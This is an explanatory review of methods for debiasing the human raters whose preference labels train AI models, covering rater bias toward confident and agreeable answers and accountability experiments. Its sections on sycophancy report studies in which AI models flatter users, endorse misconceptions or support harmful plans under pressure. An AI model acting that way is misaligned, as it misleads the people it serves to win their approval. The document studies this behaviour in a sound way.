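# Debiasing methods for human judges and their use in preference labelling for AI

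## How preference labels are made and what debiasing means

Debiasing is the effort to reduce systematic errors in human judgment. Psychologists have worked on it for about fifty years, using tasks such as trivia questions, forecasts and hiring decisions. More recently, the people who compare answers written by AI models have become an important group of judges. Developers train models on these comparisons, so a model can learn the errors that judges share. Judges may favour an answer because it sounds sure, or because it comforts or agrees with the person who asked. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists the preference for a fluent wrong answer among the common errors in such data. Few researchers have tried the psychologists' methods on these judges, so it is mostly unknown whether the methods could correct such errors.

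### From a rater's screen to a trained model

A preference label records which of two or more AI answers a person judged to be better. This person, called the rater, may be a paid annotator, an expert or a user who picks one of two replies in a chat window. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to train language models on such labels. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference labels and use them to train a second model, the reward model, to score any answer. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

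To build *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) took prompts from real conversations between users and chatbots and had two different models answer each one. A rater reads both answers and may check facts with a search engine, but may not consult an AI model. The rater then picks one of six grades, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", or rejects both answers, and writes a reason of 10 to 50 words. Three to five raters independently label each item. The team averages the three grades that are closest together, but discards the item if those three differ by more than two points.

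The raters' guidelines rank overall helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity. When a question has no definite answer, raters should generally prefer the response that addresses the uncertainty, so the guidelines as written don't reward unwarranted certainty. Raters should also skip requests for medical, legal or financial advice, including, in one example, a person who feels depressed or suicidal and asks what to do. False certainty or empty comfort could do serious harm in these conversations, which the dataset excludes by design.

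Much of what a rater expresses never reaches the reward model. Developers often collect graded preferences and then, as Lambert notes, reduce them to a binary signal: this answer won, that one lost. The usual way to learn scores from wins and losses is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a judge prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

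P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward model scores A at 2.0 and B at 1.0. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a rater will choose A 73% of the time. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice. If the rater chose A, the penalty is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the rater chose B, it is −ln 0.27, or 1.31, and training shifts the scores by a larger amount, towards B. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction, because only the difference matters.

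Developers can also use the formula to estimate the score gap from raters' choices. If 73 of 100 raters choose A, the best-fitting gap is about 1 whatever their reasons, so better content and a surer tone can produce the same result. In the last step, developers adjust the language model to raise its scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. This step can make a slightly favoured trait much more common. Some developers use direct preference optimization, which relies on the same formula but trains on the labels without a separate reward model.

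### Random error and shared bias

Raters often disagree. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reports that the people who labelled its training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Some of that disagreement is random error, as when a rater is tired, misreads a line or clicks too soon. Combining several raters' choices reduces this kind of error. If each rater independently picks the better answer 70% of the time, a majority of three picks it 78% of the time and a majority of 25 about 98%. In an earlier OpenAI project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), taking the most common choice of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The team still usually collected one label per comparison, because it wanted more comparisons.

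Averaging raters' labels does not remove an error they share, and adding raters can make the wrong label more likely. Suppose a confident tone leads each rater to pick the worse answer 60% of the time. A majority vote of three raters then picks the worse answer 65% of the time, and a majority vote of 25 picks it about 85% of the time.

Studying the votes also cannot identify the bias that raters share. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) gives each rater a number for how strongly he or she favours some trait of an answer, such as its length. It proves that the votes determine the differences between raters' numbers, as long as overlapping comparisons link the raters, but not the average. If every rater's bias rises by some amount and the true worth of the trait falls by the same amount, every predicted vote stays the same. The votes can therefore show that one rater likes confident-sounding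 answers more than colleagues do, but if all raters share that preference, the votes look the same as if confident-sounding answers were better. Telling these cases apart requires a standard from outside the labels, and Ferrara and colleagues call the choice of that standard a normative decision.

High agreement among raters is weak evidence that their labels are sound, because a bias they all share would also raise agreement. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, but they computed it after removing outlying grades and contested items. Testing the finished model on the same pool of raters does not reveal a shared bias either. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) called that practice perilous because it can show that the model fits the raters' judgments, but not whether those judgments capture what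 matters.

Shared working conditions are one possible source of shared bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters under prolonged strain may drift towards answers that offer immediate validation. This drift is still a hypothesis, and their numbers are illustrative. If a fifth of labels come from raters in that state, and the state raises their chance of choosing the validating answer by 15 percentage points, the overall preference moves by 3 points, from 0.50 to 0.53. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that is a score advantage of about 0.12 for validation. Such a shift is hard to measure when raters are clustered. With groups of 200 raters and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. Nobody has measured that correlation among preference raters.

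### Calibration and effect sizes

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of judgments that prove right. If a forecaster announces a 70% chance of rain on a hundred different days and it rains on about 70 of them, she is well calibrated at that level. If it rains on 55, she is overconfident by 15 percentage points. An AI model can be checked the same way, by counting how many of a hundred answers it presents as 90% certain are true. An answer is overconfident if it expresses more certainty than its chance of being right warrants.

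Good calibration in one field does not guarantee it in another. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* (Axt and To, 2024) reviews work on professional weather forecasters, who predicted rain with remarkable accuracy. In a separate study, forecasters answering general-knowledge questions were overconfident more often than university students, and they often claimed to be 100% sure. Similarly, an expert rater who knows the limits of her knowledge in chemistry may not know them when she labels responses on another subject.

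Researchers use effect sizes to compare methods across experiments. The most common, d, is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals vary; g is the same quantity corrected for small samples. Suppose an untrained group overstates its accuracy by 15 points on average and a trained group by 10, with a standard deviation of 10. Then d is 5/10, or 0.5, conventionally called a medium effect (0.2 is small, 0.8 large). If individuals varied twice as much, the same 5-point difference would give a d of 0.25. Nor does d measure how much bias remains after training, which in this example is 10 points.

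### What a debiasing intervention changes

A debiasing intervention is a change to a judge's motives, skills, procedure or task that is meant to reduce a systematic error. In 1982 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff traced biases either to persons or to tasks, a division that Soll, Milkman and Payne (2016) build on. The remedy for a fault in the person is to "modify the decision maker" with knowledge, training or tools, and the remedy for a fault in the task is to change the task. Some writers use "debiasing" only for the first remedy; *Mitigating Cognitive Bias*, a review for management researchers, calls the second "choice architecture". The wider sense suits preference labelling better, because a developer has at least as much control over the rater's screen as over the rater's mind. Changing the task also doesn't depend on raters noticing their own bias, which is useful because people are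 generally unaware of how biased they are, according to *Debiasing Decisions*.

Axt and To further divide the factors within the person into motivation, ability and the strategy a judge uses to reach a decision. An intervention can change any of these three factors or the task.

| Method | What happens | What it mainly changes |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | The judge expects to justify the judgment to someone else | Motivation |
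| Payment for accuracy | The judge earns more for being right, for instance on golden questions (items with a known answer, mixed into the work) or under a proper scoring rule (a formula that pays best, on average, for stating one's true probability) | Motivation |
| Training | The judge practises against a particular error | Ability |
| Warnings | The judge hears that an error is common | Ability |
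| Outcome feedback | The judge learns what turned out to be true, or what followed from a judgment | Ability |
| Consider-the-opposite | The judge looks for reasons why a first view might be wrong | Procedure |
| Slowing down | The judge takes more time or goes back over a first answer | Procedure |
| Cognitive forcing | The interface makes the judge think before seeing or accepting a suggestion | Task |

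The types of debiasing overlap. A warning may both inform a judge and make them try harder. Outcome feedback improves a judge's ability when it comes after a judgment, but showing a rater the consequences of an answer before they label it changes the task.

All these methods act before the rater gives a label. Others leave the rating process unchanged and correct the data during training. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), for example, a language model estimates the probability that a cognitive bias affected each comparison, and training then treats the suspect labels as less reliable. To use such a correction, someone must name the bias in advance and have a way to detect it in the text. These corrections can be combined with changes to how raters work.

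### Two obstacles to transfer

Psychologists who study overconfidence usually ask people a question and compare how sure they are with whether they are right. In one trivia experiment that Axt and To describe, participants overestimated how well they had done, but less so when they listed reasons why their answers might be wrong. The experiment measured people's confidence in their own answers, whereas a preference rater may not give an answer. The rater reads two texts that someone else wrote, and the error at issue is giving a text extra credit because it sounds sure.

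A rater can favor confident-sounding answers without being overconfident, meaning too certain of her own judgment. For example, because she knows she understands little about tax law, she may defer to the answer that sounds expert. Reducing overconfidence could then leave the labels unchanged or make them worse. A direct test would pair answers that have the same content but express different degrees of certainty, or pair a correct hedged answer with a wrong confident one, and count how often raters choose each answer with and without the intervention.

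Some of the older experiments are closer to labelling than the trivia studies are. Axt and To also describe one in which people judged the quality of a scientific study that did or did not fit their beliefs. Their bias weakened when they were asked whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had found the opposite result. Like raters, these participants were grading someone else's work, and they were biased towards conclusions they agreed with. The result is therefore more relevant to sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering a user who should be corrected) than to overconfidence.

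The other obstacle is that many labelling tasks have no correct answer at hand to score against, whereas most of the experiments did. Sometimes none exists, because one user likes a detailed answer that another finds too long, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* observes. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, the researchers themselves agreed only about 60% of the time when they picked the best of four texts. In other cases a correct answer exists but the rater cannot establish it in the time allowed, as is typical with an overconfident answer. Training adds to the difficulty because developers can reward mathematics and code by rule, using a program to check the result, while Wang and colleagues see a continuing need for human feedback in domains where nobody can easily verify an answer.

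Some debiasing methods need an answer key. Paying raters for accuracy requires correct answers to check their labels against. Training requires a clear criterion and feedback, according to the review by Axt and To, who point out that hiring managers have neither because they never learn how rejected applicants would have done. Raters similarly never learn how the rejected answer would have served the user. Accountability and consider-the-opposite don't require a key, but without one it is hard to tell whether they helped.

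Researchers who study decision aids for patients face the same problem. Maule and Maule (2016), in *Aiding Lay Decision Making Using a Cognitive Competencies Approach*, note that there are no "true" probabilities or utilities to check the techniques against, so evaluators have turned to substitutes such as how much patients know and how satisfied they feel. Satisfaction would be a poor substitute in labelling, because unwarranted reassurance raises it. *How Can Decision Making Be Improved?* (2009) offers a stricter standard, that a good decision is one the person would still endorse on cool reflection and would also endorse if someone else had made it. A developer could apply this standard by having raters judge a sample of pairs again later, with more time. That would expose hasty labels, but it would miss a preference for confident answers that persists after reflection.

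## What raters reward: confident and reassuring answers

Raters miss more errors in answers that sound confident, and they tend to choose the more agreeable of two answers. The evidence on confidence comes mainly from one experiment in 2023. Researchers have studied agreement and comfort more often. A large study from October 2026 found that the preference for agreement is modest on average and varies with the kind of claim the user makes. It may also depend on whether the judge is someone outside the conversation or the person the answer is about.

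### How a confident tone affects raters

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) varied how assertive AI answers sounded and checked whether raters found fewer mistakes in the more assertive ones. The models wrote summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. A hidden instruction told them either to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or to be cautious and uncertain. One group of crowdworkers scored the overall quality of each answer from 1 to 5, a second group marked its errors, and a third rated how assertive it sounded. The researchers also checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

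The crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive answers. Compared with answers written without any instruction about tone, cautious answers had more factual errors according to the crowdworkers but fewer according to the researchers. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

The experiment did not fully separate tone from content, because the hidden instructions changed both. The cautious instruction raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, although the main comparison leaves refusals out. The researchers used their own judgment as the standard of accuracy.

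Quality scores rose with assertiveness, with a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't show that assertiveness caused the higher scores, because people may also perceive good answers as more assertive. In another part of the study, which covered 900 answers, refusals lowered quality scores most, and factual errors lowered them much less. When raters saw answers written for a different request, they correctly marked them as irrelevant but also as less factual, despite instructions to judge facts in absolute terms. Raters' general impression of an answer seems to affect their specific judgments, so asking about accuracy separately may not remove the influence of tone.

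The raters in this study scored answers and marked errors. They did not pick winners, so the results don't show how often a confident wrong answer would beat a hedged correct one. They do suggest that raters can value a less assertive style. At the same level of quality, raters found answers from Command 52B, a model made by the company Cohere, less assertive than answers from Meta's Llama 2 13B. (Two of the three authors worked at Cohere.)

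### Agreement in existing preference data

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for traits that predict which answer raters choose. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer for the AI company Anthropic. The language model GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or closer to the user's views. The researchers then fitted a version of the Bradley-Terry formula in which a weighted sum of features replaces the difference between two scores:

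P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of the feature, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they have the same amount. Each α is the weight of that feature in raters' choices. Matching the user's views was among the most predictive features, but truthfulness also made raters more likely to prefer an answer. With everything else equal, no single feature changed the probability that an answer was preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. A change from 50% to 56% corresponds to a weight of about 0.24.

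The researchers also tested raters directly, using 266 common misconceptions. Crowdworkers without internet access chose between an answer that explained the user's mistake and one that persuasively endorsed it. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The endorsements were unusually strong because the researchers generated 4,096 candidates for each one and used a reward model to pick the best.

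A good answer agrees with a user who is right, so a preference for agreement is not by itself a bias. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) separated agreement with users who are right from agreement with users who are wrong. They sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of three datasets and kept those in which the user made at least one claim. An AI grader labelled each claim as valid, invalid, contested or one of several other types. It also rated how agreeable each answer was on a seven-step scale, from a strong challenge to explicit validation. In a check on 299 items, the grader matched the majority of three human judges 92% of the time.

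The main measure is the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one. This margin does not account for how much more agreeable one answer was than the other.

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Preferred answer less agreeable | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
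| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Ties are common and exaggerate the differences between the datasets. Excluding ties, raters preferred the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and about 52% of the time in Community Alignment. In the Bradley-Terry formula, 59% corresponds to a modest score advantage of about 0.36, though training may enlarge it.

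Much of the advantage was deserved. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also counted inappropriate agreement, meaning answers that failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting. The preferred answer had this fault slightly more often than its rival, by 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. These averages hide large differences between kinds of claim, as the agreeability margins show:

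| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or other people | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or other people | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Invalid, from a user open to correction | +6.7 | −3.5 | +4.1 |

In Chatbot Arena, voters often favoured the more agreeable answer when a user's moral or interpersonal claim was wrong. The margin was +23.4, the clearest sign of a harmful preference. In Community Alignment, the margin for such claims was −2.3, slightly in favour of the less agreeable answer. The preference for agreeable answers was generally stronger when users sounded defensive or asked for validation.

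### Whether the rater's role explains the difference

The three datasets gave people different tasks. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers picked the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. On Chatbot Arena, an open website, users vote between answers, usually from two different models. For Community Alignment, a project designed to study diverse values, annotators in five countries compared four answers at a time. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that Chatbot Arena voters may simply choose the answer they like, while Community Alignment annotators may think more explicitly about values. If so, developers could reduce unwarranted agreement by changing who the raters are and what they are asked to do.

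The comparison can't prove this, because the datasets also differ in what people judged. Chatbot Arena has more invalid claims and many more defensive users than HH-RLHF. Community Alignment has more conversations about morals and about how users see themselves. Comparing only invalid moral claims removes part of this difference, but the claims and answers still differ between datasets. In nearly 70% of the pairs in Community Alignment, the two answers were equally agreeable, so its annotators had fewer chances to reward agreement.

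Some of the groups may also be small, since Bhattacharjee and colleagues report results for any group with more than 100 comparisons. In a group of 100 comparisons, half of them ties, chance alone could move the margin by about 14 points in either direction. If the true margin in such a group were zero, a result of −2.3 could easily occur by chance, but +23.4 would be unlikely.

The role explanation doesn't fit all the results either. If people reward agreement most when they judge as real users, Chatbot Arena should show a stronger overall preference for agreement than HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers only imagined being the user. When ties are excluded, the two preferences are about equal. For invalid claims from users who were open to correction, Chatbot Arena's margin was negative and Community Alignment's was positive. Among Community Alignment's American annotators, the margin for invalid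 factual claims was +10.1, so its procedure did not always prevent a preference for agreement.

Language is a less likely explanation, since the overall margin was still only +0.7 in the English part of Community Alignment. The choice of grader matters somewhat more. The overall margin was also positive in all three datasets with two other AI graders, but the graders often disagreed about which answer in a pair was more agreeable (kappa 0.29 to 0.41).

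An experiment could settle the question by showing raters the same pairs of answers and randomly assigning them different instructions. One group might choose the answer they like, another the answer that would serve the user best, and a third might imagine being the user. Any difference between the groups' choices would come from the instructions.

### Judging a stranger's conversation and judging one's own

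A user who rates an answer to their own question knows more about the situation than a third-party rater, who knows only what the user chose to write. But the user is also the person the answer advises, praises or contradicts, and so has more reason to want a flattering one. In the misconception test, the crowdworkers were not the users who held the false beliefs, and Sharma and colleagues expected this distance to make their choices more reliable.

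Users seem to dislike an assistant that resists them. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, made four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. They told an "objective" version to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful, told two others to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and gave a baseline version no special instructions. They tested all four on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, while a simulated user kept pressing for a different answer. At the end, the objective version was right 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6%, the mildly sycophantic version 44.7% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%. All four scored 53–54% on a general-knowledge test without pressure, so the instructions changed how readily the model gave way but left its knowledge much the same.

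In a separate study, 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions. They rated the objective version lowest for respect, at 3.66 out of 5, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version. They were also less satisfied with it than with any other version and trusted it less than the baseline. However, neither sycophantic version was rated significantly better than the baseline, which already tended to agree with users. On one test with two possible answers, where 50% would be neutral, the baseline sided with the user's stated view 71.7% of the time. People may therefore give lower ratings for open disagreement without giving much higher ratings for heavier flattery.

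These results don't show that people knowingly prefer false answers. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on factual questions but approval in policy discussions, where there was often no correct answer to reject. Their instructions also changed tone and agreement together, so participants may have disliked the tone in which the objective version disagreed.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on advice about personal conflicts, with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being a person in a real dispute from an online forum, where members had judged that person to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either supported the person or agreed with the forum. In the other, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model for eight rounds.

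All three groups rated the supportive advice higher in quality. On a seven-point scale, the difference was 0.64 and 0.90 points in the two groups with imagined conflicts and 0.46 points in the group with their own conflicts. Participants were also more willing to return to the sycophantic adviser. A warm, human-like style did not significantly change the quality ratings, which suggests that people responded to the support itself and not just to friendly wording.

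After discussing their own conflicts with the sycophantic model, participants also rated themselves about 25% more in the right than those who had talked to the other model, and were about 10% less willing to make amends. Many called sycophantic models "objective" or "fair". A user who rates such an answer highly may be sincerely reporting a view that the answer has just strengthened.

The live-chat comparison in the preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) was between a model instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified and one instructed to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Participants may therefore have been avoiding condemnation as much as seeking praise.

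Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, added a neutral option. They had 500 people briefly discuss a personal situation with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI. All three AIs had the same instructions on tone, and their labels concealed which was which. When asked which one they would most like to continue with, 54.6% of participants chose the sycophantic AI, compared with a third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say that its advice was the most useful. A preference label would record their choice but not this reason.

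The evidence that strangers make better raters than users is indirect. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the preference for supportive advice was smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, but this comparison is uncertain because one setting involved a single written reply and the other a long chat. None of these studies had a stranger and the user judge the same answers, which would be the most direct way to measure the effect of a personal stake.

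### When reassurance is warranted

Reassurance is warranted when it fits what is known about the user's situation and doesn't comfort the user by endorsing something false, unsupported or harmful. Bhattacharjee and colleagues give the example of a user whose landlord ignored black mould for six months while the user's daughter developed breathing problems. The user plans to destroy the landlord's ratings with reviews from multiple accounts. Both sample answers express sympathy, but the sycophantic one also supports the plan. The better one says that the anger makes sense, advises against fake reviews and suggests one honest review with documentation.

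The better answer in this example is also sympathetic, so a rater who penalised all sympathy would penalise it too. The rater has to judge the plan separately from the feelings behind it. This is harder when nobody can check the user's account, such as when someone says their boss shouted at them. Under the grading rules for such claims, the rater treats the experience as grounded in reality unless specific features suggest distorted thinking.

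Unwarranted reassurance can also sound uncertain. In another of the examples, a user asks how vaccines cause autism. The sycophantic answer calls the science complex and still debated, which avoids contradicting the user. The better answer says firmly that the scientific consensus rejects the link. Raters who learned only to reward hedging might choose the sycophantic answer. Raters need to compare an answer's certainty with the strength of the evidence.

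The evidence on confidence therefore can't be used as evidence on comfort, or vice versa. Hosking and colleagues varied assertiveness in tasks such as summaries and product descriptions, where few people would be looking for comfort. The studies of agreement and advice did not separately vary how certain the answers sounded. Ibrahim and colleagues came closest, in an experiment where 391 people discussed a personal situation with either a sycophantic or a neutral AI. The sycophantic AI scored higher for recognising people's strengths (d = 0.73), for emotional support (d = 0.54) and for giving them certainty about what to do next (d = 0.39). The two did not differ significantly in practical information. A reassuring answer can thus make users feel more certain without itself being overconfident.

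Raters also have good reason to dislike some disagreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues counted answers that strongly challenged a valid claim, and found that preferred answers did this less often than rejected ones in every dataset. The difference was 4.1 points in Chatbot Arena, 2.5 in HH-RLHF and 0.7 in Community Alignment, and each was larger than the corresponding difference for inappropriate agreement. An intervention that made raters suspicious of all agreement could weaken this reasonable preference along with the harmful one.

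## Making judges answer to an audience

Accountability, or having to justify a judgment to someone else, can make people think harder, but it can also make them agree with their audience or defend what they have already said. The effect depends on who the audience is and when the judge learns about it. Much of the early research comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his collaborators, who studied how people judge policies and one another. Some AI developers already ask raters to give written reasons or compare raters' choices with the developers' own, so these raters have an audience even if the practice wasn't meant to reduce bias.

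### Known and unknown audiences

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people about four disputed policies: affirmative action quotas, tuition fees at the University of California, a freeze on nuclear weapons and capital punishment. Some participants learned that their answers would be confidential and that researchers at another institution would analyse them. The rest expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a taped conversation. Some of them knew nothing about that person's views, while others knew that the person was consistently liberal or consistently conservative.

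The researchers also varied the order of the tasks. Some participants wrote down their thoughts on each issue before marking their opinions on a scale, and others marked their opinions first. All the participants who would have to justify their opinions knew this from the start.

Two coders scored the written thoughts for complexity, from 1 to 7. A one-sided statement scored 1. A statement that recognised two sides scored 3, as when someone felt that some crimes deserve death but worried about executing an innocent person. Explaining when each side should prevail raised the score to 5. The opinion scale also ran from 1 to 7, with higher numbers meaning more liberal views.

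| Audience | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, opinion first | Opinion, thoughts first | Opinion, opinion first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

People's thinking was most complex when they did not know the audience's views and had not yet committed themselves. Tetlock and his co-authors call this preemptive self-criticism, in which people who cannot predict which objections they will face try to anticipate several. The improvement was modest, since the average score of 2.05 was below the score for clearly recognising two sides.

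People who knew their audience's views shifted their own opinions towards those views, but only if they had written down their thoughts first. Tetlock and colleagues had expected conforming to be a quick way of avoiding effort. The written thoughts had also shifted towards the audience's views, and they accounted for part of the change in opinion. Participants seem to have imagined the other person's point of view and partly adopted it. A rater who conforms in this way may sincerely believe the label she gives.

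People who had already marked an opinion used their written thoughts to defend it. Accountability lowered the complexity of these thoughts from 1.64 to between 1.32 and 1.47. People with no audience wrote equally complex thoughts whether they marked their opinion before or after writing, so commitment alone did not have this effect.

None of these policy questions had a correct answer, so the experiment shows how people reasoned but not whether they judged better. Other experiments used tasks with checkable answers.

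### Effects on accuracy and confidence

Tetlock and Kim (1987), in *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, showed participants how real people had answered 16 items on a personality test. The participants then predicted those people's answers to 16 more items and said how confident they were. One group was anonymous. A second group learned before seeing the first set of answers that it would have to justify its predictions, and a third learned this only after seeing them.

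The group that knew in advance made more accurate predictions than the other two groups, and its confidence better matched its accuracy. A late announcement did not give the same benefit, which suggests that accountability works by changing how people take in evidence. Once people have formed an impression, being asked for reasons may not make them reconsider what they read.

A later experiment reproduced only part of this result. Ruscio (2000), in *The Role of Complex Thought in Clinical Prediction*, gave 112 students information about men from a study at a veterans' hospital and analysed the responses of 106 students. The students predicted a score for antisocial behaviour for each of 100 men and gave a range that they were 75% sure contained the true score. Half of the students expected to justify their strategy to their peers in a taped discussion.

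The students were badly overconfident. The typical student's ranges contained the true score 38% of the time, and even the best student reached only 62%. Accountability brought students closer to the 75% target when all the information they received was relatively useful for the prediction, but not when the researcher added weak information. Accountability had no effect on accuracy in any condition.

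The two tasks differed in several ways, so it is unclear why accuracy improved in one and not the other. Ruscio told the students which information was strong and which was weak, so they may have had less to gain from thinking carefully. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and Helversen (2017) also found no improvement in accuracy in two experiments where people had to justify their judgments on randomly selected trials, an arrangement that resembles a spot check on raters.

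Tetlock and Kim, like Ruscio, measured how confident people were in their own predictions. Neither experiment tested whether accountability makes people less easily swayed by someone else's confident tone.

### Irrelevant detail and long, warm answers

Considering more information helps only when it is relevant. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, asked 160 students to predict the grades of a student, Robert, and the likelihood that a therapy patient was a child abuser. Some participants received only relevant facts, such as whether Robert studied 3 or 31 hours a week. Others also read that he was cheerful, played tennis or racquetball a few times a month and had never dated anyone for more than two months. In a pretest, at least 80% of people had judged each of these details useless for predicting grades.

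Irrelevant details usually pull predictions towards the average, which psychologists call the dilution effect. Accountability made this effect much stronger. The table shows how far predictions were from the average, in grade points for Robert and in points on an 11-point scale for David.

| Prediction | Accountable | Relevant facts only | With irrelevant details | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
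| Robert's grades | No | 0.58 | 0.32 | 45% |
| Robert's grades | Yes | 0.62 | 0.11 | 82% |
| David's risk | No | 2.35 | 1.45 | 38% |
| David's risk | Yes | 2.55 | 0.45 | 82% |

Accountable participants seem to have tried to use everything in front of them. One took Robert's short relationships as a sign of emotional instability, and another took his cheerfulness as a sign that he was superficial. Caution alone doesn't explain the effect, because when accountable participants had only relevant facts, their predictions were about as extreme as everyone else's, and extra relevant evidence made them more extreme. The effect occurred even though the instructions had said that participants might not find the information useful.

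A long, warm answer gives an accountable rater more irrelevant material to consider. Suppose a user asks when a tax return is due. One answer gives the correct date in a sentence. The other gives the wrong date, sympathises about the stress of paperwork and adds a paragraph on why taxes exist. The rater should clearly prefer the correct answer, but if she expects to explain her choice, she may feel she should also weigh the sympathy and the background, and might then rate the short answer as only slightly better.

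Dilution moved predictions towards the average and not past it, so on its own it would weaken the rater's preference without reversing it. However, a careless slip or a liking for warmth could more easily reverse a weak preference. This is an inference from predictions about people, and nobody in the experiment compared two texts. It also doesn't mean that accountable raters should ignore length and warmth. If the extra paragraphs contain useful advice, the experiment suggests that accountable raters would give it more weight, as they should.

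Telling raters what matters might limit the harm from accountability. Ruscio looked for a similar harm and did not find it. Accountable students weighed strong and weak information much as other students did. He had told them which information was weak. Guidelines could likewise state that an error on the main question outweighs a pleasant tone, but neither experiment tested whether such an instruction protects accountable judges.

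### Answering for the process or the outcome

Process accountability makes people answer for how they reached a judgment, while outcome accountability makes them answer for whether it proved right. Many researchers have preferred process accountability because laboratory studies linked pressure for results to anxiety, less complex thinking and a reluctance to abandon failing decisions. Those studies usually lasted a single session, so people had little chance to learn.

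Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, compared process accountability with outcome accountability over ten months in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a research agency of the US intelligence services. The 1,850 participants could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether Russia would annex more Ukrainian territory before 2015. They could update their forecasts and write reasons for them. After all participants had received the same training, the researchers randomly assigned them to process accountability, outcome accountability or an equal mixture of the two.

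Half of each process score came from behaviour that had gone with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often and linking to sources. The other half came from trained forecasters, who rated how useful the written reasons were and how well they applied the training. Outcome scores used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the stated probabilities and what happened. For a question with two possible answers, a forecaster who gave 75% to the correct one would score:

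(1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125

A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible scores 2. Averaging the forecasts within each group gave scores of 0.277 for outcome accountability, 0.297 for the mixture and 0.330 for process accountability. The difference between outcome and process accountability was small (d = 0.23), though it grew over the season. Among individual forecasters, it was even smaller and depended on the measure of error.

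A separate comparison suggests that some accountability is better than none. Forecasters without accountability scored 0.411, compared with 0.282 for an outcome-accountable group. Chang and colleagues caution that these groups were not well matched, and the unaccountable forecasters also received no training or feedback. The lack of training probably explains little of the gap, because outcome-accountable forecasters did equally well without training elsewhere in the tournament, but the lack of feedback could explain more.

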